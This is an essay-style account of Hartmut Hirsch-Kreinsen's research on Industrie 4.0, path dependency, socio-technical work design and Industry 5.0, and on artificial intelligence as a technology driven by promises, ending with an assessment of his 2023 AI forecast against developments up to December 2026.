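Michael ten Hompel, a logistics engineer, contributed technical expertise. In 2014 he and Hirsch-Kreinsen wrote a framework paper that treated Industrie 4.0 as a socio-technical system, and they named a joint project after it. *Social Manufacturing and Logistics* (Ittermann, Niehaus and colleagues, 2016) reported on the project, which was meant to produce a guiding vision of the technological, organisational and social challenges. In a chapter with the same colleagues, Hirsch-Kreinsen noted that engineers, business associations and politicians had concentrated on the "intelligent"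 product and its path through the supply chain. The project set out how work in Industrie 4.0 factories could be organised, rather than how it had changed.

The records show only roughly who contributed what. Ittermann is the first author and Niehaus the second author of both the 2015 study and the project report. The study's table of contents credits no chapter to a single author. Niehaus and Ittermann also wrote the review of research in the second edition of *Digitalisierung industrieller Arbeit* ("The digitalisation of industrial work"), which they edited with Hirsch-Kreinsen. In 2021, Ittermann and Hirsch-Kreinsen published a framework for human-oriented work design.

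The title page of that second edition lists Jonathan Niehaus as an editor, but TU Dortmund's list has "Falkenberg, J." for the same book. A Jonathan Falkenberg also edited the 2025 special issue of the journal *Arbeit* with Hirsch-Kreinsen and Ittermann. Judging from these records, Niehaus and Falkenberg are almost certainly the same person under a new surname.

### Path dependency

In *Arbeit 4.0*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2018) turned from what might happen to what companies had done so far. He argued that industrial companies were showing path dependency, the tendency to fit new technology into their existing organisation and division of labour. Small improvements to existing processes pay off fairly quickly, which encourages companies to continue in the same direction. Changing direction costs more and is riskier, so most companies avoid it.

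His figures on adoption came from other researchers. In a 2016 survey by two German economic research institutes, 46.5% of production companies had not yet looked into the new digital technologies, and almost 37% used them at most in part. More than half of the companies with fewer than 50 employees had not looked into them, compared with about 18% of those with more than 200.

The Dortmund researchers studied 33 mostly small and medium-sized companies in the metal, furniture and process industries and in logistics. They usually interviewed managers and works councils and toured the plant. About six companies were pioneers, 20 took limited steps after watching others, and five were sceptical or unsure.

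In one small metal company, production workers used to phone a colleague when they needed parts, but he was sometimes on a break or forgot the order. They now order on a tablet, and he sees the orders in sequence on a smartwatch. He and the production workers welcomed the change, which reduced stress and hardly altered their jobs. A larger metal supplier went further and moved part of its production control from the office to the machinists, who could then use live data to decide the sequence of jobs, but they had long made some of these decisions informally.

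Experience also remained necessary where the computer model failed. An appliance maker had optimised a sheet-metal process by simulation, but the metal kept tearing. The technicians could not find the cause until they called in an experienced forming specialist, who recognised that the tool was too sharply curved.

Hirsch-Kreinsen also gives economic reasons for the slow change. Old machines often still work well, small companies lack money and know-how, and the returns are uncertain. One company abandoned a workshop information system because connecting it to the planning system would have brought unplanned costs.

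Hirsch-Kreinsen concedes that these were interim results that he had not yet analysed systematically, and that he used them selectively to illustrate his argument. They are more useful for explaining how path dependency works than for showing how common it is. The surveys are better evidence that adoption was slow, but they do not rule out rapid change later. He himself mentions Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's argument that a new technology can take a long time to show measurable effects, as the steam engine did. His 2016 forecast also needed correcting, because the pioneers turned out to be mostly larger companies with long production runs, including carmakers.

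In a statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Hirsch-Kreinsen also described digital change in most industrial companies as gradual and closely tied to their existing structures.

### The digitalisation of simple work

In *Digitalisation and Low-Skilled Work*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2016) set out four possible paths for simple work: automation, upgrading, digitalised simple work, and a conservative path on which the jobs stay much as they are. Although simple work looked like the easiest to automate, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2017) concluded a year later in the journal *Arbeit* that one should not expect digital technology to replace it across the board.

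Two company cases help to explain this. A chair maker repeatedly tried to replace its semi-skilled seamstresses with robots and failed, because the women worked more flexibly, wasted less material and could feel small differences between fabrics. At a household appliance maker, the number of product variants was growing fast. The company installed a system that uses lights to guide workers to the right part, which let it keep its low-skilled staff without training them for more complicated work.

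The lights protected those jobs but gave the workers no new skills. Both cases date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot show how much of the seamstresses' judgement newer machines could take over.

### Socio-technical design at a packing table

To guide companies' choices, Hirsch-Kreinsen relies on the idea of the socio-technical system, which treats a production unit as three interdependent parts (technology, people and organisation) that should be designed together. The idea goes back to the Tavistock Institute in London and Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 study of British coal mining. The idea's main principle is joint optimisation, which aims at both good work and efficient production. In *Industry 4.0*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) argues that designers should therefore work on the three interfaces between the parts.

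One example is a small logistics company from the 2018 cases that sends out spare parts for a carmaker, although he did not analyse it by interface. Its packing area had depended on many confusing paper slips. The company planned to put tablets on the packing tables, which workers would use to log in to an order, look up the packing instructions and see their time next to the target time. Forklift drivers got screens showing their next five to ten orders.

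- **Technology and people.** The tablet can dictate each movement, or it can help the packers decide. Hirsch-Kreinsen prefers the second use and wants such systems to adapt to what each worker already knows. A newcomer might see every step, while an experienced packer sees only what is unusual about the order.
- **People and organisation.** Packers can do nothing but pack, or they can also plan and check their work and move between tasks. He calls the second arrangement holistic, since it combines carrying out a job with organising it. In this company, packers could change tables after finishing an order, which gave them at least some variety.
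- **Organisation and technology.** The software can place decisions about the sequence of orders in a central office or in the packing area. The company let drivers and packers continue to vary the sequence, because supervisors and workers thought this had proved its worth when something went wrong.

The company could also use the same equipment to control work much more strictly. Hirsch-Kreinsen noted that the drivers had already lost some discretion and that the company could later impose a rigid sequence. The target times on the tablets would also make it easy to put pressure on the packers.

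The 2023 article draws on about 23 company cases from 2014 to 2019. In networked logistics, the researchers found clear polarisation. Supervisors' jobs became more complex, while simple packing and assembly jobs were cheaper to keep than to automate. Hirsch-Kreinsen was still fairly optimistic that skills would rise, but he based this partly on the expectations of managers and experts, which are weaker evidence than the polarisation his group had observed.

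### The 2026 essay

Three years later he was considerably more sceptical. In *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026) still values the approach because it gives managers and employees a common basis for discussing alternatives. But he now calls it "voluntaristic", meaning that it treats good work as a matter of will and design and neglects conditions outside the workplace. In the abstract of the Dortmund working-paper version, he instead calls it "overly simplistic".

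One such condition is cost. According to the research he cites, human-centred work pays off economically only in the long term, while the costs and risks come early and are hard to calculate. This deters small companies in particular. Customers and suppliers also shape a company's work, and a design that suits skilled assembly may not suit a warehouse. With artificial intelligence, the division of tasks between person and machine can change from one situation to the next, so designers cannot settle it permanently.

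He also asks whether everyone wants the work that designers consider good. His group found that low-skilled logistics employees often preferred restrictive, predictable routines because these were familiar and less stressful, and that employees had several times rejected experiments such as group work. He gives no figures. The preference may also partly reflect the jobs these employees have had, or a suspicion that more responsibility will come without more pay. Still, it is a serious problem for an approach that promises participation, because designers who follow employees' wishes may have to leave the routines in place.

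The criticism also applies to his own work. In 2023 he called Industrie 4.0 a "design project", although he already mentioned management resistance, labour regulation and training as conditions for success. He has also qualified his view of path dependency. He now thinks many companies, such as carmakers and their suppliers, need disruptive leaps in technology or business models to survive.

#### Industry 5.0 and the loss of momentum

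In 2021 the European Commission presented Industry 5.0, a concept that puts human-centred work, sustainability and resilience first. Its supporters consider Industrie 4.0 too focused on technology and economic gain. They want to start with social and ecological goals and choose technology to fit them. They also expect better work to help achieve the wider goals. Ralf Kopp and Antonius Schröder, for example, see it as contributing to a more humane working life and a more democratic ecological transformation. In 2023 Hirsch-Kreinsen welcomed the concept for putting workers' well-being at the centre of production.

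Hirsch-Kreinsen no longer entirely accepts the contrast that supporters of Industry 5.0 draw with Industrie 4.0. He argues that Industrie 4.0 was not predominantly technology-centred, because the union and social scientists brought work into the debate early on. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 study, in which Ittermann and colleagues wrote that a technology-centred perspective clearly dominated. The debate may have broadened afterwards, but the supporters of Industry 5.0 have a point about how it began.

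His main doubt is whether companies will take part. He finds that few have joined the discussion, and that German experts see Industry 5.0 as unnecessary competition for Industrie 4.0. Industry 5.0 would also mean different things in different countries, since works councils in German-speaking countries have much stronger rights over the design of work than employee representatives in many other countries. The Commission also tied it to the European Green Deal, which has lost political importance.

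For Industrie 4.0, Hirsch-Kreinsen relies on data that Christian Lerch and colleagues published in 2024. According to his summary, German manufacturers had introduced hardly any cutting-edge applications in recent years, and investment by small and medium-sized companies had stagnated or partly fallen, although advanced applications had increased in some large companies and equipment manufacturers. He gives no percentages, so the size of the setback is unclear.

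He also reports that many works councils now see digital technology merely as a means of cutting jobs, and that unions are turning from designing work to defending plants. A union representative told him, "The hut is burning." Government research policy has shifted towards artificial intelligence and space technology. According to the Social Research Center Dortmund, he, Ittermann and Falkenberg had already subtitled the 2025 special issue of *Arbeit* "Beyond Industrie 4.0".

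He expects Industrie 4.0 and Industry 5.0 to lose political weight, and the cause of human-centred work to lose it with them. In 2016 he had already classed Industrie 4.0 as a "promising technology", meaning one whose development is driven by shared promises about what it will do. The adoption data and his contacts in the programme and the union give some support to his forecast for Germany. He has much less evidence for the rest of the EU, and he says it is unclear how far Industry 5.0 has spread there.

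## Artificial intelligence as a technology driven by promises

In his research on the boom in artificial intelligence (AI), Hirsch-Kreinsen asks why interest in the technology keeps returning after disappointments. In *Artificial intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) argues that promises about what AI will do have driven it in every phase. He considers the usual explanation, that computers became faster, data more plentiful and methods better, too narrow. He developed the argument in a book of the same year, *Das Versprechen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The promise of artificial intelligence"). He wrote most of the related papers with Thorben Krokowski, who belonged to a research training group at the Social Research Centre Dortmund.

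### How a promise becomes a field

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip set out the concept of a promising technology in 1998. In their account, researchers, companies and ministries have to decide whether to put money and years of work into a new technology before anybody knows whether it will work or be profitable, and a promise gives them a basis for deciding.

In Hirsch-Kreinsen's version, a few people interested in the technology first make a general promise about it. The promise has to be vague enough for a professor, a start-up and a ministry each to find their own purpose in it. It also needs a visible link to current research, or outsiders will dismiss it as the pipe dream of a few "technology freaks". The people it convinces join in and help draw up a research agenda, which they can use to apply for funding. The first results let them make the promise more specific, which brings in more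 people. If this continues long enough, it produces a socio-technical field, meaning a stable network of institutes, companies and public bodies around one technology. If the results fall too far short, disappointed participants leave and the field shrinks.

A promise doesn't have to be accurate to have this effect. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023), in *„False Promises“ der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, quote Geels and Smit, who wrote in an earlier study that such promises "do not strive for truth or accuracy" but are meant to influence how a technology develops.

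Hirsch-Kreinsen first applied the concept to Industrie 4.0, in a 2016 working paper on the programme's emergence, language and ambivalent character. German supporters of AI later referred to Industrie 4.0 when making their own promises.

### German AI since the 1970s

For his history of German AI, Hirsch-Kreinsen analysed policy statements, preprints, websites and specialist publications, reinterpreted his own earlier findings on digitalisation, and conducted 19 interviews between October 2021 and February 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski 2023) gives the number of experts as 16, three of whom took part in a second round. Ten were AI scientists and six were from neighbouring disciplines and fields of application. The group included several retired members of the first generation of German AI researchers.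 The federal research ministry, which played a part in this history, funded the project, though his account of German research policy is critical.

The history begins in February 1975, when about 30 scientists met at the University of Bonn. They belonged to a small, informal group within computer science and worked on theorem proving, language processing and image recognition. They agreed to send round a newsletter, and Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski treat its first issue, of 25 May 1975, as the first written promise of German AI. By then, the grand promises of the 1950s had led to fierce criticism in the United States and Britain and to the first "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dried up. According to the experts, this hardly affected the Germans.

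In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told the annual conference of the German Informatics Society that AI had great economic potential. He was promoting expert systems, programs that apply rules to a specialist task such as diagnosing an illness or looking for minerals. Two years later Japan started a large programme to develop a new generation of computers, and German officials and electrical companies also became interested in AI. But expert systems spread very slowly. By the end of the decade, companies were cutting back their AI research and officials had become sceptical. Hirsch-Kreinsen describes the field as having proved unstable and crumbled.

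During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers continued with less money and fewer big promises. In 1993 a computer scientist described AI as on the path to normality. Researchers worked on statistical machine learning and returned to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. They could also use the institutes left from the boom. Jörg Siekmann, then one of the leading AI scientists, wrote in 1994 that no other country in Europe had a comparable research structure.

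The present boom began after 2010, when neural networks, large amounts of data and much more computing power came together. Its supporters promised higher productivity, better living conditions and help with climate change. The national academy of engineering, acatech, coordinated much of the discussion between scientists, companies and politicians. In its AI strategy of 2018, the federal government called AI a key technology and promised lasting investment. Critics hardly slowed the boom. Officials and researchers made the critics' objections about ethics and transparency part of the research agenda. Hirsch-Kreinsen thinks the field is stable this time because science, business and politics all have an interest in keeping it going.

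### Promises or technical progress

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski call technical progress a necessary condition of AI's development, but not a sufficient explanation of its ups and downs. The disagreement is therefore about how much promises add to the explanation.

Some of Hirsch-Kreinsen's best evidence comes from the 1970s, when AI research grew in Germany but was in crisis in the United States and Britain. Researchers in all three countries had much the same methods, so technical progress alone can't explain the difference. The 1980s show that a promise can attract money long before there are results. The money can have effects even when the promise fails, as it did then by paying for institutes that survived.

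The 1990s are harder for him to explain. He writes that renewed promises have always driven AI, but by his own account this was a period of few promises in which researchers prepared the methods of the next boom. His theory also doesn't easily explain why the boom of the 1980s collapsed and that of the 2010s did not, since supporters made large promises in both decades. The obvious difference is that neural networks did things that expert systems could not. Promises seem to explain quite well why funding arrives early and why governments join in, but technical progress better explains why the current boom has lasted.

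The documents and interviews Hirsch-Kreinsen uses show what people promised and believed, but they cannot show how much people would have invested without the promise. Germany is also a difficult case for studying the boom after 2022, because an American company released ChatGPT. He says that German AI cannot always be separated from developments abroad.

In a review with the same title as the book, *Das Versprechen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the Göttingen sociologist Michael Faust (2024) pointed out another gap in Hirsch-Kreinsen's account. He praised Hirsch-Kreinsen for examining the role of science as well as that of technology companies, and warmly recommended the book, although he found it repetitive and in a few places contradictory. His main objection was that it neglects investors, lenders and financial analysts. AI gets far more money from private funding rounds and the stock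 market than from public programmes, and there too people have to believe in a shared promise. The omission is surprising because Hirsch-Kreinsen had published on finance and innovation since 2010. The book probably leaves out some of the best evidence for its thesis as a result.

### Why the promises persuade

In *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) explain why two AI winters have not made people more careful, beginning with the name "artificial intelligence". Even experts disagree about what it covers, so people who hear about a specialised program easily think of a machine with general intelligence. Words such as "learning" and "autonomous" encourage this by describing computers as if they were people. John McCarthy introduced the name in 1956, and the book quotes a description of it as a brilliant PR coup.

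The second reason is the belief that AI will spread regardless of what anyone does. Politicians call it a key technology that the country must not miss, and the German government has compared it with the steam engine and electricity. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski reject this as technological determinism. A company that wants to use AI has to collect suitable data, adapt the software to its own processes and often reorganise work around it. Most promises leave out this work and tend to present a few successful high-tech companies as if everyone could copy them.

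The authors trace the lasting appeal of AI to the older myth of an intelligent machine. Their examples range from Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete in Greek legend, to the computer HAL in Stanley Kubrick's *2001*. In the January 2023 article, Hirsch-Kreinsen adds that AI is also politically attractive because it seems to offer objective solutions to problems like the climate crisis without slow and quarrelsome democratic procedures. He calls this "solutionism", a term he borrows from the writer Evgeny Morozov.

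All this explains how people can oversell a technology, but the same rhetoric can accompany a technology that works, so one can't tell from the rhetoric which promises are false. The *„False Promises“* paper sometimes overlooks this difference. It cites an expert who called ChatGPT evolutionary rather than revolutionary because it built on earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. ChatGPT did build on those models, but a series of small improvements can still add up to a large change in a short time.

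Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski are similarly critical of the AI developers who called for a moratorium in 2023. They suspect that such warnings confirm the belief that AI is overwhelming and distract from the people and organisations that use it. They concede that anyone who demands regulation also assumes that society can influence the technology. This weakens their charge of determinism considerably, because people who thought AI unstoppable would not ask for a pause.

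In November 2025, Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen published another essay on the subject, which the Social Research Center Dortmund lists as *Once promised, forever believed?* Its subtitle refers to the "blind spots of AI promises".

### "Trustworthy AI" as a European label

The European Union and the German government also promised that Europe would compete with the United States and China by developing trustworthy AI, which a European Commission expert group defined as lawful, ethical and robust. Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022) asked in the subtitle of *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe* whether this was a distinguishing feature or a sales trick.

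Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski gave a fuller answer a year later in *Trustworthy AI* (2023), where they doubt that trustworthy AI is a specifically European idea. Canada had made ethics a main concern of its AI strategy in 2017, India, Brazil and Australia followed with similar documents, and a 2021 Chinese white paper included trustworthiness and fairness among its aims. Even in Germany the label had limited appeal. The government's expert commission on research and innovation criticized the country's technological backlog in a long 2022 report, but did not once use the words "trustworthy" or "ethical" in connection with AI.

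They found the discussion mostly political and remote from companies. Developers want to be first on the market, and one interviewee said ethical problems naturally do not come first for them. Users in industry often see no connection between a general guideline and their own application. Rules also varied greatly between fields. A personnel expert described software for selecting job applicants as a "Wild West" full of "junk", while medicine and autonomous driving already had strict controls.

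Comparing strategy papers is a rather weak test of whether Europe is different, because almost any government can declare itself in favour of fairness. Binding law is a better test. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when the two authors wrote their article. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. This makes the European approach more distinctive than the two authors expected, though it doesn't show that European AI is more trustworthy or sells better because of it.

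### The 2023 forecast in December 2026

Hirsch-Kreinsen finished the first version of the January 2023 article before ChatGPT came out. In it he weighed up three possible futures for AI.

He thought a new AI winter was unlikely because too many institutions had invested in the technology. He had "well-founded doubts" about artificial general intelligence, a machine that could handle all kinds of tasks as people do. He questioned whether researchers could overcome the technical obstacles in the foreseeable future, and mentioned critics who think they never will.

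Hirsch-Kreinsen expected the routinisation of AI, in which existing methods would improve step by step and specialised systems would become an ordinary part of the things people use. He didn't think machine learning would be enough by itself, since it often failed to give robust and explainable results. He therefore expected researchers to combine it with symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and concepts, and he advised the government to pay more attention to such hybrid systems. In 2024, with language models already in wide use, he and Krokowski repeated that AI would probably develop incrementally. They acknowledged that it had surpassed people in many fields, but called the idea of an imminent breakthrough an exaggeration.

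He was right that no AI winter would come but largely wrong about what AI can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reports the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

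Mathematics has changed just as quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it the following month, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. In December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. One of its models had found the argument, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

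Hirsch-Kreinsen did not foresee anything like this speed of progress. He had expected AI to succeed in clearly defined fields and to struggle with the unexpected. Its progress in software and mathematics arguably fits that expectation, because both are clearly defined fields in which a computer can check the answer, but METR also finds progress on tasks that are hard to score.

His forecast about symbolic methods was half right. Both proofs passed a check by computer programs that apply explicit logical rules, but the models that found the arguments are still learned networks. The symbolic part is therefore mostly a tool the models use, whereas he had expected a second component built into the system. His concern about explainability has held up better. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms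 has proven difficult.

Hirsch-Kreinsen may also have been right about companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that its use at work is rising gradually. His work on path dependency would suggest roughly this pattern.

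These figures have limits too. McKinsey counts companies, not money, so its figure can't show whether the effect has grown in the companies that report one. Some customers are certainly paying a great deal. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached 100 billion dollars in annualised revenue by July. As with Industrie 4.0, slow adoption now does not rule out rapid change later.
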